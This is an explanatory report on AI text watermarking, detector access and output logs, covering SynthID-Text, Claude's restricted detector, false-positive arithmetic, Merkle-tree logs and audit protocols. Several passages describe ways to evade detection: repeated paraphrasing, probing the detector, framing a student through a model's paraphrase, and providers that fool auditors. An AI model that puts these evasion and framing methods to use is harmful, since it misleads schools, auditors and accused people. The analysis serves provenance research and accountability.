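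According to the European Commission, any affected person may also complain to a market surveillance authority. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. An authority with access to the detector could repeat the test on a disputed essay, but it would still have to establish that the provider had supplied the key and threshold used in the original test. A cryptographic commitment to the key would help, but the Code does not require one.

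### The argument over restricted access

The drafters say they let providers restrict text detection because the results are unreliable. A member of the public might take a positive result as proof that AI wrote the text, or a negative one as proof that a human did.

Probing is another reason to restrict access to a detector. The Code requires signatories to protect access where uncontrolled use could compromise the watermark, and it encourages rate limits on queries. With open access, a student who had used a model to write an essay could keep editing it until it tested negative. Rate limits would slow him down, but even a single query would tell him whether he had edited enough.

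The main objection is that the accused person cannot test the claim against her. If she had access to the detector, she could submit essays she wrote before the model existed, and any positive result would be an error. Without access, she has to ask the school that accused her, or find a researcher or civil society organisation willing to help.

Restricting access also does not make the results more reliable. A school receives the same low-confidence result that the provider withholds from the public, and its staff may not understand false-positive rates. A result that is too misleading to show a student is also a poor basis for accusing her.

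The argument that people could probe the detector to learn how to evade it is stronger, but it applies mainly to texts that someone can still change. Once a school has received an essay and accused the student, the wording is fixed. The provider could then let the student check that essay with the detector, along with a few older ones whose dates the school can confirm, without much helping people who want to evade detection. The Code allows this but does not require it.

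California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio. A photographer accused of passing off an AI image as her own could therefore use the tool herself. Providers may reasonably limit access to address demonstrable security risks. The Act doesn't cover text, so it gives a student accused of using AI to write an essay no right to a detector. AB 853, passed in 2025, moved the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect.

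## Claude's text watermark and its restricted detector

Anthropic restricts text detection, as the Code permits. It announced Claude's text watermark on 14 August 2026 in *How Claude’s text watermark works*, which describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. It promised a detection service "soon".

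### What Anthropic marks and who can check

By 3 December, Anthropic listed 19 models on its support page as carrying the watermark, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark appears in text from Anthropic's own products and in text customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Text from six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes any of three sampling settings from its default. Temperature controls how strongly the model's choice is weighted towards the most likely tokens, while top_k and top_p discard all but the most likely candidates before the model picks one.

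The detector was still in private preview on 3 December. Organisations entitled to access under the Code can apply, as can selected companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to expand access but gives no date. Stellman (2026) pointed out on 20 November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people cannot test for the mark. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker, but it reads only signed metadata in files.

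A positive result indicates that Claude was probably involved with the text, perhaps only to proofread or translate it. The more Claude changes, the more likely the mark is to be detectable. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the mark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few for detection. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so an essay that a student writes in Polish and has Claude translate would probably test positive, even though the EU guidelines exempt translation from marking.

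A negative result has several possible explanations. A human or another company's model, whose mark Anthropic's key cannot detect, may have written the text. Claude may also have written it if the passage is short, somebody has paraphrased it, the model did not yet support marking, or a developer changed the settings on one of the six older models.

### How SynthID-Text chooses a token

The green-red scheme raises the probability of green tokens and then draws once. SynthID-Text draws many candidates from the model's unaltered probabilities and lets the key decide among them. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure for each new token:

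1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the watermarking key. The result is a random-looking number called the seed.
2. Several functions use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1. These g-values look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities. With three functions it draws eight, and the same word can come up more than once.
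4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher value under the first function goes through, and a random choice settles any tie.
5. The winners meet in new pairs under the second function, and so on. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

Anthropic's example of a free choice is the word that follows "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the eight draws and their g-values are as follows.

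| Word | Times drawn | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, two of the "overcast" draws meet "grey" and lose. The other two meet each other, so one of them advances. "Windy" ties with the third "grey" and advances by random choice. In the second round, "overcast" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. "Overcast" then wins the final, so the software writes it. If the four preceding tokens were different, the g-values would be too, and "grey" might win.

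Dathathri and colleagues mostly used tournaments of 30 rounds. Actually running one would require more than a billion candidates, but software can calculate its effect on the probabilities instead. On Gemma 7B, a small Google model, this increased the time per token by 0.57 per cent.

When each match has two candidates, the tournament does not change a word's probability on average over all seeds. For example, if two words have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent in a single round, both draws produce the first word 49 per cent of the time, so it wins automatically. The draws differ 42 per cent of the time, and the first word wins half of those matches because the g-values are random. Its overall probability is therefore still 49 + 21, or 70 per cent. Google also compared ratings for about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 per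 cent, which was not statistically significant.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

When both candidates in a match are the same word, the g-values can't affect which word wins, so the winner has a value of 1 half the time, as in unmarked text. When the candidates differ, the winner has a value of 1 three-quarters of the time, because its value is 0 only if both candidates' values are 0.

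If the model rates two words as equally likely, the draws differ half the time and the first-round winner's average value is 0.625. If it gives "Obama" a 99.9 per cent probability after "Barack", the average is 0.5005, which is almost no signal. Later rounds contribute less because earlier rounds have already narrowed the choice. With two equally likely words, the average falls to about 0.609 in the second round.

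The same arithmetic explains why Anthropic expects a sparser watermark in factual passages and code, although code comments leave more freedom than the instructions do.

Larger and more advanced models tend to predict the next token with more certainty, and training on human feedback can increase that certainty. Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on models of two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Detection rates for Claude may therefore be lower than the ones they reported.

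SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero, as long as top_k and top_p leave at least two candidate tokens. The method therefore does not explain why all non-default settings are a problem for six Claude models. The cause is more likely to be how Anthropic added watermarking to those models, but the company has not given a reason.

### The score and the threshold

To test a text, the detector recomputes the g-values of the tokens that actually appear and averages them:

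Score = (1 / mT) × Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, xₜ is the token at position t, and rₜ is the seed at that position. Unmarked text should score about 0.5 on average, and marked text should usually score higher.

With 30 rounds, a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 g-values. If these behave like independent coin tosses, the standard deviation of an unmarked text's score is 0.5 / √6000, or about 0.0065. A threshold of 0.515 would flag about 1 in 100 unmarked texts, and a threshold of 0.5275 about 1 in 100,000. An essay that scores 0.52 would be flagged under the first threshold but not the second.

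Suppose a large school system submits 10,000 essays, all written by humans. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of false flags is 0.1, so there will most likely be none, while at 1 in 100 it is 100. A requester shown only "detected" cannot tell which threshold the provider used.

Anthropic gives neither a threshold nor an error rate in its announcement or on its support page. In August, Every noted that Anthropic had not published the watermark's exact production settings. The United Nations University argues that false positives on human writing are less likely than people assume, because marked text is a small part of everything a model could plausibly write. That is a fair point about what the method can achieve, but the actual false-positive rate depends on the threshold the provider sets.

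Researchers, including Dathathri and colleagues, often report results at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Brookings, an American think tank, considers even that rate probably too high for education. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's results for its own watermark at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token psychology passages and 95 per cent of 400-token ones.

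Suppose the school system also receives 500 essays of 400 tokens written by a watermarked model, and that OpenAI's figures apply to them. The detector would flag 475 of these along with 100 human essays, so more than one in six accusations would be false. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would nearly eliminate false accusations, but the detector would miss more of the 500.

Dathathri and colleagues describe a third option, in which the detector abstains when the score is inconclusive. In one experiment, abstaining let the detector identify 95 per cent of the marked texts it classified, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. An "uncertain" result would help a school that might otherwise treat a borderline score as proof. It would also give a dishonest provider a plausible excuse for withholding an unwelcome result, unless the provider had published its rule for abstaining beforehand.

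Anthropic says its key can be used to determine how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. That likelihood depends on both the detector's score and how common Claude's text is among the submissions, so the score alone does not give it. The same is true of the p-value in the green-red test.

### What outsiders could notice and what they could prove

Any company that runs both a model and its detector, including Anthropic, could commit the offences below. Nobody alleges that Anthropic has lied about a result or misused a submitted text.

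A student whose own essay is flagged cannot tell whether the provider lied or an honest detector flagged it by chance. An approved researcher can test the detector on texts whose origin she knows. If she submits 1,000 essays from 2015 and gets three positives, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is not credible. She still could not show that Anthropic had broken a promise, because it has not published a rate. A clean result would not settle the student's case either, since a provider could answer the researcher honestly and lie about one essay.

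Anthropic did not mention a commitment to its key in the announcement, so a court that repeated the test could not rule out that the key had been swapped. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, finding a key that flags a particular essay would take about a hundred tries.

False denial is even harder to expose. Suppose Claude writes a libellous article and the provider reports no watermark. Innocent explanations include paraphrasing, mixing with other text, and an older model with changed settings. The person who prompted Claude could rule out most of these by generating a long article at the default settings and having an approved organisation submit it unchanged. Repeated failures to detect a watermark would show that the marking or the detector does not work, but not which one, or whether the fault was deliberate. Failure to detect a watermark in an article found on a website would not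 show even this.

Rejected applicants know they were refused and can show the rejection, but they then have to argue that it was wrongful. During a private preview, applicants may also be unable to tell a refusal from a slow queue.

Restricted access also makes inconsistent answers harder to discover, because fewer people can compare their signed results.

The requester would see almost no sign of the last offence, reading submitted texts. To check a leaked document, a newspaper must show it to an AI company, which may be the subject of the story.

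### Testing for omitted marks

Silent omission is easier to investigate, because an auditor can generate as many test texts as she can pay for. She needs more texts to rule out a smaller omission.

Suppose she tests 300 texts and every one is positive. If 1 per cent of the provider's output were unmarked, the chance that 300 random samples would include none of it would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the unmarked share is below about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 samples, all positive.

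This calculation depends on the detector catching nearly every marked text. A detector that catches 80 per cent would miss about 60 of the 300 even if the provider had marked them all. The auditor can reduce these misses by asking for long answers on open-ended subjects, but her conclusion then applies only to that kind of text and to the models, settings and region she sampled.

The provider must also be unable to recognise her. If it can identify her account or her style of prompting, it can watermark everything she receives and leave other users' text unmarked. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of similar behaviour at Meta. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public library. It then ran the same searches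 and deleted the advertisements they turned up, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than the public did.

Finally, the auditor's test of the provider's marking works only if the provider's own detector gives truthful results. A detector that always returned "detected" would get a perfect score. She can catch this by including old human texts, but a provider that keeps its outputs could recognise the 300 samples as its own and report a watermark that is not there.

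An outsider might be able to check for the watermark without the detector. With a fixed key, the same four preceding tokens always produce the same g-values. If the outsider had a model continue the same four tokens thousands of times after different openings, a SynthID-Text watermark should favour the same words each time, and other words after a different four tokens. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their usual configuration somewhat reduces the variety between responses. It would be difficult to separate the watermark's effect from the model's own tendencies. A provider could also hide the pattern by switching off the watermark whenever a four-token context had appeared in an earlier response. Even if the outsider found such a pattern, she would know only that some keyed watermark was running, not whether the official detector tested for it.

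### What AuthPrint and oblivious audits test

Two recent proposals assume a dishonest provider, although neither concerns text watermarks. *AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) addresses a company that passes an audit with one image generator and then quietly substitutes a cheaper one. During certification, a trusted verifier collects images from the approved model, secretly selects some pixel positions, and trains a neural network to predict the values at those positions from the whole image. The network predicts well on the approved model's images and badly on a substitute's, so a large error indicates a switch.

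In tests on two families of image generator, StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion, the detector caught 95 per cent of its targets with a false-positive rate close to zero. AuthPrint moves the secret from the provider to the verifier, so the provider no longer controls the answer. But the verifier must be trustworthy, and the provider must show it the real model during certification.

AuthPrint's method does not carry over easily to detecting omitted text watermarks. It relies on a change in what the model tends to produce, but SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities on average. If the provider switched the watermark off, a verifier without the watermarking key would find little evidence of the change in any single text.

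Godinot and colleagues address the problem of an auditor whom the provider can recognise. Their protocol tests whether a yes-or-no classifier, such as one that decides on loans, favours one group over another. An ordinary audit of this kind is easy to cheat. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a one-percentage-point gap in approval rates by changing two answers.

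In an oblivious audit, the provider must answer many more queries than the auditor will use. It sends the auditor a digest that commits it to all its answers. The auditor then retrieves a subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries she looks up. Because the provider does not know which answers she will use, it has to falsify more of them to be confident of passing.

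The auditor can include queries whose correct answers she already knows. Godinot and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one exposes the provider as

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where k is the number of these queries, m of the n answers are false, and q is the probability that the provider cannot recognise such a query. If q is 1 and the auditor has 20 known answers, a provider that changes 2 answers in 400 gets caught about 10 per cent of the time. If it has to change 40, the figure is 88 per cent.

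A watermark detector also gives yes-or-no answers, so an auditor might adapt the protocol to measure its error rates on texts of known origin. Godinot and colleagues did not test this. The provider would still know about the audit, and could answer honestly during it while using a different detector for everyone else. The protocol hides which answers count, but it does not prove that the answer about a particular student's essay was correct.

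### Text detection at Google and OpenAI

Google has watermarked Gemini's text for longer than Anthropic has watermarked Claude's, but Google's public checker does not accept text. The marketing agency Opace reviewed Google's pages on 30 October 2026 and found that the tool accepts only images, video and audio.

Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, so other developers can watermark the output of their own models. They choose their own keys and, as Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains, need a detector trained for each configuration. These detectors cannot test for Gemini's watermark without Google's key.

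OpenAI had held back its earlier text watermark, but on 5 October 2026 it announced a new one, textGrain, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. textGrain also adds a statistical signal to the model's choice of words. OpenAI said it would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers anywhere can turn the mark on for selected models in OpenAI's API, where it is off by default.

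Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's detector, and OpenAI decides each case individually. The detector reports only whether it finds a mark, as Rijo notes, and does not identify the user. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because it could miss marks or give false positives. Anyone can use OpenAI's verification tool for images and audio.

| Provider | Text marked by default | Who can check text | Published accuracy |
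|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in private preview | None in its announcement or on its support page |
| Google | Gemini app and website | Not the public, whose checker does not accept text | 2024 research results, mainly for small open models |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case | About 80 per cent at 200 tokens and 95 per cent at 400, for psychology texts |

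Of the three, OpenAI has told requesters the most about how often its detector might be wrong. However, its figures describe a test with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and the working detector may use a different threshold. OpenAI's regional policy also makes it harder to establish that a watermark was wrongly omitted, because an unmarked ChatGPT answer may have come from a user in Canada. An unmarked answer from Claude Fable 5.2 is a sign that something may have gone wrong, wherever the user was.

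## Looking a text up in the provider's log

A provider that keeps its model's outputs can search them for a disputed text instead of testing the text for a watermark. The search also works on code and stock answers, where watermarks are weak. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) suggests that this could be the most accurate method where the law permits it, and that parties to a lawsuit could ask for access to the provider's database. An affidavit in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, cited in *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), has already used a defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent.

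### A search that tolerates paraphrasing

A search for exact wording fails as soon as someone rewrites the text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, designed a search for similar content instead:

1. The provider's software converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores it.
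2. When a requester submits a text, the software converts it in the same way.
3. The software compares the new vector with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity score.
4. The answer is positive if that score exceeds a threshold the provider has chosen.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the vector of the submitted text and yᵢ is the vector of the i-th stored output. An unaltered output scores 1.

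Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard search-engine formula that looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. They stored 3,000 answers from GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, and had another model heavily reword and reorder them. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, BM25 caught 97.8 per cent of the reworded answers, the vector search caught 87.7 per cent, and the green-red watermark test caught 55.8 per cent. BM25 probably did best because names and technical terms tend to survive paraphrasing.

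The main experiment used two databases of 15 million outputs each, one based on Project Gutenberg's books and the other on Wikipedia. At the same false-positive rate, BM25 found 97.3 per cent of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4 per cent of the Wikipedia ones. With queries of 20 words, it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases. Longer queries improved detection, but the improvement levelled off at about 50 words.

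Krishna and colleagues think that even a 1 per cent false-positive rate is probably too high in practice. They have no formula linking the threshold to the error rate, as the binomial test does for a green-red watermark, so a provider would have to estimate the rate from samples of human writing. A search that works correctly can also return a misleading match, because if a model has recited the Gettysburg Address, the log will contain Lincoln's speech. Krishna and colleagues suggest recognising such cases by also searching the model's training data. A log also covers only one company's models, and people who run an open model on their own computers leave no central record.

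### Larger logs and repeated paraphrasing

Every stored output is another chance for a human text to match by accident. To hold the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, the provider must raise the similarity threshold as the log grows, and the search then misses more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged the log from one million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 98.3 to 97.3 per cent for books and from 90.0 to 80.4 per cent for Wikipedia.

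A real log would be far larger. Krishna and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's traffic in 2023 at 2 billion visits a month, or about 5 terabytes of text. Suppose a provider used a threshold that flags 1 per cent of human essays when checked against 15 million records. If every record were equally and independently likely to match by accident, the same threshold would flag about 74 per cent of human essays against 2 billion records. The real figure would probably be lower, because accidental matches cluster on popular subjects. Krishna and colleagues are optimistic about larger logs because two long texts rarely agree throughout, but they had no database of that size to test.

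They also suggest letting a teacher restrict the search to the weeks when an assignment was open, which would reduce accidental matches and computing time. *SEFD* (2024), which presents a later detector that also searches stored outputs, describes the need for a very large collection and the computing power to search it as a significant limitation.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, attacked the search by paraphrasing each text several times in a row, using a database of 1,000 outputs of about 300 tokens each. The search still caught nearly all the texts after one round, but its accuracy fell below about 60 per cent after five. Human raters judged that about 70 per cent of the paraphrases preserved the content well. A student with a paraphrasing tool who accepts some loss of quality can therefore evade even a small log.

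### A log its owner can edit

The accuracy figures assume that the provider keeps the log honestly. If a school submits an essay on Friday, a dishonest provider could add the essay to its log with Tuesday's date and report a match. It could also delete a genuine record.

The provider could also search the log selectively without altering it. It could skip a favoured customer's records, choose a time window that excludes the day in question or, as with a watermark, set the threshold after seeing the score.

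Krishna and colleagues argue that a provider has good reason to keep a log because the log could help it prove its innocence in a lawsuit. But a search that finds no match proves little if the provider ran it alone. In *SoK*, a survey of systems that use logs to hold operators to account, Hicks (2023) warns that operators can manipulate what they disclose. One of his examples is Horizon, the accounting system linked to one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice.

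### A true record behind a false accusation

A user can misuse the log even if the provider is honest. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a teacher who gives a student's essay to the model and asks for a paraphrase, which the provider stores. When the teacher submits the original essay to the detector, the search finds the similar paraphrase and reports a match. This attack worked every time in their experiments.

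Song and Shahabi's rule, which counts only text the model was unlikely to write, would exclude an exact copy of the essay. It might not exclude the paraphrase, because the model could have worded the paraphrase in many ways. The provider would have to compare the output with the prompt to see that the user had supplied the content. But under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider may log only outputs. Logging only outputs protects users' privacy but leaves out the evidence that would clear the student.

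A timestamp may help instead. Suppose the student hands in her essay on 6 March and the teacher has it paraphrased on 9 March. The logged paraphrase cannot be the source of an essay the school received three days earlier.

Now suppose a classmate finds her draft and pastes it into the model on 4 March. The record is older than her submission and falls within the weeks of the assignment. She can refute it only by showing that her text existed before 4 March. An email she sent on 2 March with the draft attached would show this. The file date on her laptop would be weak evidence, since she could have changed it. A student who wrote offline and showed nobody her work may be unable to prove that her essay came first.

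### Fixing the log's contents with a Merkle tree

All this assumes that the log's own dates are reliable. A provider can make them checkable with a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of records into a single hash:

1. When the model finishes an output, the provider's software hashes it together with the time and a random number. The random number stops outsiders from confirming guesses about short outputs.
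2. The software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.
3. The provider signs the root and publishes it where it cannot change it later, for instance with several independent archives.
4. To prove later that the tree contains a record, the provider discloses the record and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root.

If a tree has eight records, with hashes h₁ to h₈, the provider can prove that it contains record 3 by disclosing that record and three hashes.

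| Step | Hash the provider supplies | What the requester computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | h₃, from the record itself |
| 2 | h₄ | h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄) |
| 3 | h₁₂ | h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) |
| 4 | h₅₆₇₈ | Root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) |

H is the hash function, and h₁₂ is the hash of h₁ and h₂ together. If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the tree when the provider published the root. The requester learns nothing about the other seven records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion records needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

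If the provider swapped record 3 for another text, h₃ would change, and so would h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root. So once the provider has published Tuesday's root, it cannot add Friday's essay to Tuesday's tree. It can add the essay to Friday's tree, but then the proof leads to Friday's root. The requester should rely on the root's publication date, because the provider can write any time in the record. With daily roots, the provider can still backdate a record by up to a day.

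Certificate Transparency uses the same structure to record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. As Hicks explains, each log keeps one growing tree, and a short proof shows that each new version contains everything in the previous one.

| Offence | Ordinary log | Log with published roots |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation | The provider adds a record after seeing the text | It must have had the text before it published the root |
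| False denial | It deletes the record or reports no match | Provable only if somebody kept the record and its proof |
| Refusal | It does not search | No change |
| Inconsistent answers | It searches differently for different requesters | Two signed roots for one period prove a contradiction; two search results may not |
| Silent omission | It never stores the output | No change |
| Reading submitted texts | The query contains the text | No change |
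| Evasion | The user paraphrases repeatedly | No change for a similarity search; any edit defeats an exact match |
| Framing | The user has the model repeat someone's text | No change, and the provider can now prove that the record is genuine |

Even in the case in the first row, a provider that sees a text early could falsely log it. If a student checks a draft with the provider's detector before handing it in, the provider could log the draft as its model's output that same day.

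### Missing records and edited texts

If the provider never logs a record, a Merkle tree cannot reveal the omission. The root will be correct for the remaining records, and every proof will verify. Hicks notes that sound cryptography does not stop a malicious operator from interfering with what reaches the log.

Certificate Transparency limits this problem because Google's Chrome browser requires a certificate to appear in at least two logs, which gives website owners a strong reason to make sure theirs are there. But nobody rejects an essay because it lacks a log entry, and a student who hands in generated work is better off if the provider leaves it out of the log.

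Deletion is only slightly easier to detect. The root still depends on the deleted record's hash, but an outsider cannot tell which text that hash came from. The user who received the output could prove what the text was if she had kept the record, its random number and the proof. Otherwise, an outsider cannot distinguish a provider that is hiding evidence from one that is deleting old entries as the Code requires.

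Edited text causes a different problem, because any edit changes the hash. Some Merkle trees keep their entries in sorted order so that the operator can prove a particular hash is absent. If a student changed one word of a generated essay, the provider could give the school a valid proof that the log does not contain the edited version, but the school could not use that proof to determine whether the essay was generated.

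A similarity search would find the edited essay, but the requester would have to trust the search. If the provider returns a matching record, an inclusion proof shows that the record is genuine, and the requester can judge the similarity herself. If it returns nothing, she cannot tell from the root whether the provider searched every record. Hicks notes more generally that publishing a database's hash does not guarantee honest answers to queries about it.

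### Records that both sides sign

Xing and colleagues' system, Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), gives the user her own evidence. Each exchange contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an early prompt or response breaks the chain. Merkle trees combine the branches of each conversation and all the conversations in an account. The user's device and the provider's server both sign the account's root.

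If a server later alters a response, the new text won't match what the server signed. The server also cannot add a conversation without the user's key. The user's devices compare the roots they receive to detect a server that shows them different histories. In one realistic configuration with 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added 0.9 per cent to storage.

Xing and colleagues rejected a single public log like those of Certificate Transparency because conversations, unlike certificates, are private. Their system suits a user who wants to prove what a chatbot told her. It is less useful to a school, since a student who handed in generated work has no reason to produce the transcript. But it could help expose the teacher who had an essay paraphrased, because the signed exchange includes his prompt, and anyone who obtained it would see that he had supplied the essay.

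### What the log and the query reveal

Even a search that returns only "match" or "no match" can expose users. An employer who suspects someone is drafting a complaint could submit likely wordings until one matches. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted requesters such as teachers, capping the number of queries, removing private details and withholding the matching record.

Keeping the logged record private conflicts with proving the lookup's result. If the match is exact, a proof reveals little because the requester already has the text. But if the match is a paraphrase, an accused student needs to see the stored output to judge whether the two texts are similar, and that output may come from a stranger's private conversation.

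Deletion requests can also conflict with detection, because a cheat could ask the provider to erase his data before anyone searches for it. Krishna and colleagues argue that, under EU data protection law, detection is reason enough to override such requests temporarily.

The query exposes the requester too, because the provider has to read a text to search for it. Private information retrieval can hide some queries. Cao, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Committed Private Information Retrieval*, explain the earliest scheme, which uses two servers with identical copies of a database. Suppose a requester wants entry 3 of eight:

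1. She picks a random set of entries, say 2, 5 and 7.
2. She asks the first server to add those entries together, using a form of addition in which two copies of the same entry cancel out.
3. She asks the second server for the sum of entries 2, 3, 5 and 7.
4. She adds the two answers. Entries 2, 5 and 7 cancel, which leaves entry 3.

If her random set already contains entry 3, she leaves it out of the second request. Each server receives what looks like a random selection, but the servers can identify the entry by comparing requests.

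Cao and colleagues also require a commitment to the database to be published before the search. This lets the requester reject a false entry even if all the servers collude, although by colluding they will learn what she asked for. Two of the three versions the researchers built were reasonably fast, needing, for example, less than a second of computing on the requester's side to fetch 3 megabytes from a 3-gigabyte database.

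With the two-server method, an AI provider would have to give another company a copy of its log. The provider could share only hashes, sorted into numbered groups by their first digits. The requester could then hash her text and privately fetch the matching group. Because she does not know the random numbers, the hashes would have to omit them. Anyone who had the hashes could then again test guesses about short outputs.

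Certificate Transparency has the same problem, because a browser that asks a log to prove it contains a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Phan (2019), in *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data*, tried to hide these requests by splitting the work between two servers that do not cooperate. The basic system took about 2.5 seconds to read a 4-kilobyte file and handled one request at a time. Phan's improvements made it faster, but still too slow to meet the project's goals.

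These methods fetch an entry from a known position, so they could hide a search for exact wording. A search for similar content is much harder to do privately because it has to compare the text with the whole log. The protocol of Luan and colleagues uses a watermark test instead of a log and hides the text during the test.

### AnchorRegistry and the key the user never had

A student could use an early date in a public registry to refute a false accusation. *Trustless Provenance Trees* (Moore, 2026) describes AnchorRegistry, a service Moore founded that registers digital works on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. The company submits every registration, so users do not need cryptocurrency. As a result, the blockchain always shows the company's address, and outsiders cannot tell whether a user requested a registration or the company made it on its own.

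Moore's solution is a secret key, K, that the user's browser generates and never sends to the company. The browser computes a commitment:

Φ = H(K‖C)

Here H is a hash function and K‖C is the key followed by C, the registration's unique identifier. The browser sends the company only Φ and C. The blockchain program that accepts registrations checks that Φ is not zero, but it cannot check who chose the key.

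Moore argues that a user therefore cannot falsely accuse the company of registering something without her permission. In his proof, if she reveals a key that fits the commitment, she shows that she made the registration. If she does not, Moore says she is in effect claiming to have broken the hash function, so her accusation fails.

The second case does not hold, because the company can invent a key of its own:

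1. It picks a key, K′, and reserves a new identifier, C′.
2. It computes Φ′ = H(K′‖C′).
3. It submits a registration in the user's name with Φ′, which the blockchain accepts because Φ′ is not zero.

The user cannot reveal K′ because she never had it, and the hash function is sound. A dishonest user who withheld the right key would look the same. Moore assumes that the company never learns the user's key, but the company does not need the key for this attack.

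The user has a partial defence if the company adds the false registration to a series she has already started. Moore's scheme also ties the whole series to her original key, so she could reveal that key and show that it fits the series but not the disputed entry. But she could have created the entry herself with a second key to blame the company. Revealing her key would also let anyone claim the series.

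If every registration needed a digital signature that matched a public key known to be the user's, the company could not create a registration in her name. VCT requires the user's signature on the account's root for a similar reason.

The flaw does not affect the date. A student who registers a hash of her essay on 2 March can later prove that the text existed by then, which would show that it did not originate in a model output logged on 4 March. The registration would not show that she wrote it, because she could have registered an essay that a model wrote on 1 March.

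### Making the outputs searchable by everyone

Another approach is to publish the outputs so that nobody has to rely on the provider's search. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, issue guidance for websites that host text. A reader could highlight a passage and, within one click, see any provenance data and any exact matches elsewhere on the web. The memo calls these matches "fuzzy provenance" because they do not always exist or reveal where a text came from.

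AI companies could also let search engines index what their free chatbots write. Each conversation would have its own dated page, showing the responses but not the prompts. A provider could then no longer refuse a search or choose which records it covers. If the provider later deleted a page, other people's copies could expose the deletion. The provider could still leave a conversation out from the start or publish an invented one.

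The proposal depends on removing personal information from the responses. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that readers might still identify a user by combining several responses. It suggests deleting precise locations and shuffling the order of the responses. It also considers letting users opt in or opt out, but says this may greatly reduce reliability.

The index would cover only free chatbots, partly to limit storage and partly because competitors could train their own models on the published text. A student could therefore avoid the index by paying for a subscription. They could also evade the search by changing a few words in each sentence, because it finds only exact matches.

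This would make it easier to frame someone for using AI. The memo proposes to label these pages clearly, for example as a "ChatGPT Record", and to rank them above other matches. If someone pasted Maria's 2019 letter into a free chatbot and asked for a copy, anyone who searched for her words would find them under that label, without the prompt that asked for the copy. She could use the page's date to clear herself only if she could prove that the letter was older.

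## Watermarks that anyone can check with a public key

A provider can let anyone check a text for its watermark without publishing what its model wrote. It signs the model's output with a private key, hides the signature in the wording and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can then run the detector on their own computer. Fairoze and colleagues designed such a scheme partly because a provider has a conflict of interest when it tests for its own model's text. They also wanted people to be able to test private text, such as a summary of their medical records, without handing it over.

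### How the signature gets into the text

The provider generates a key pair and a random string, which it publishes with the public key and uses in every hash. The marking then works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block in the ordinary way.
2. The software hashes the block and signs the hash with the private key. The signature is a string of bits.
3. It adds redundant bits so that the detector can later correct a few errors.
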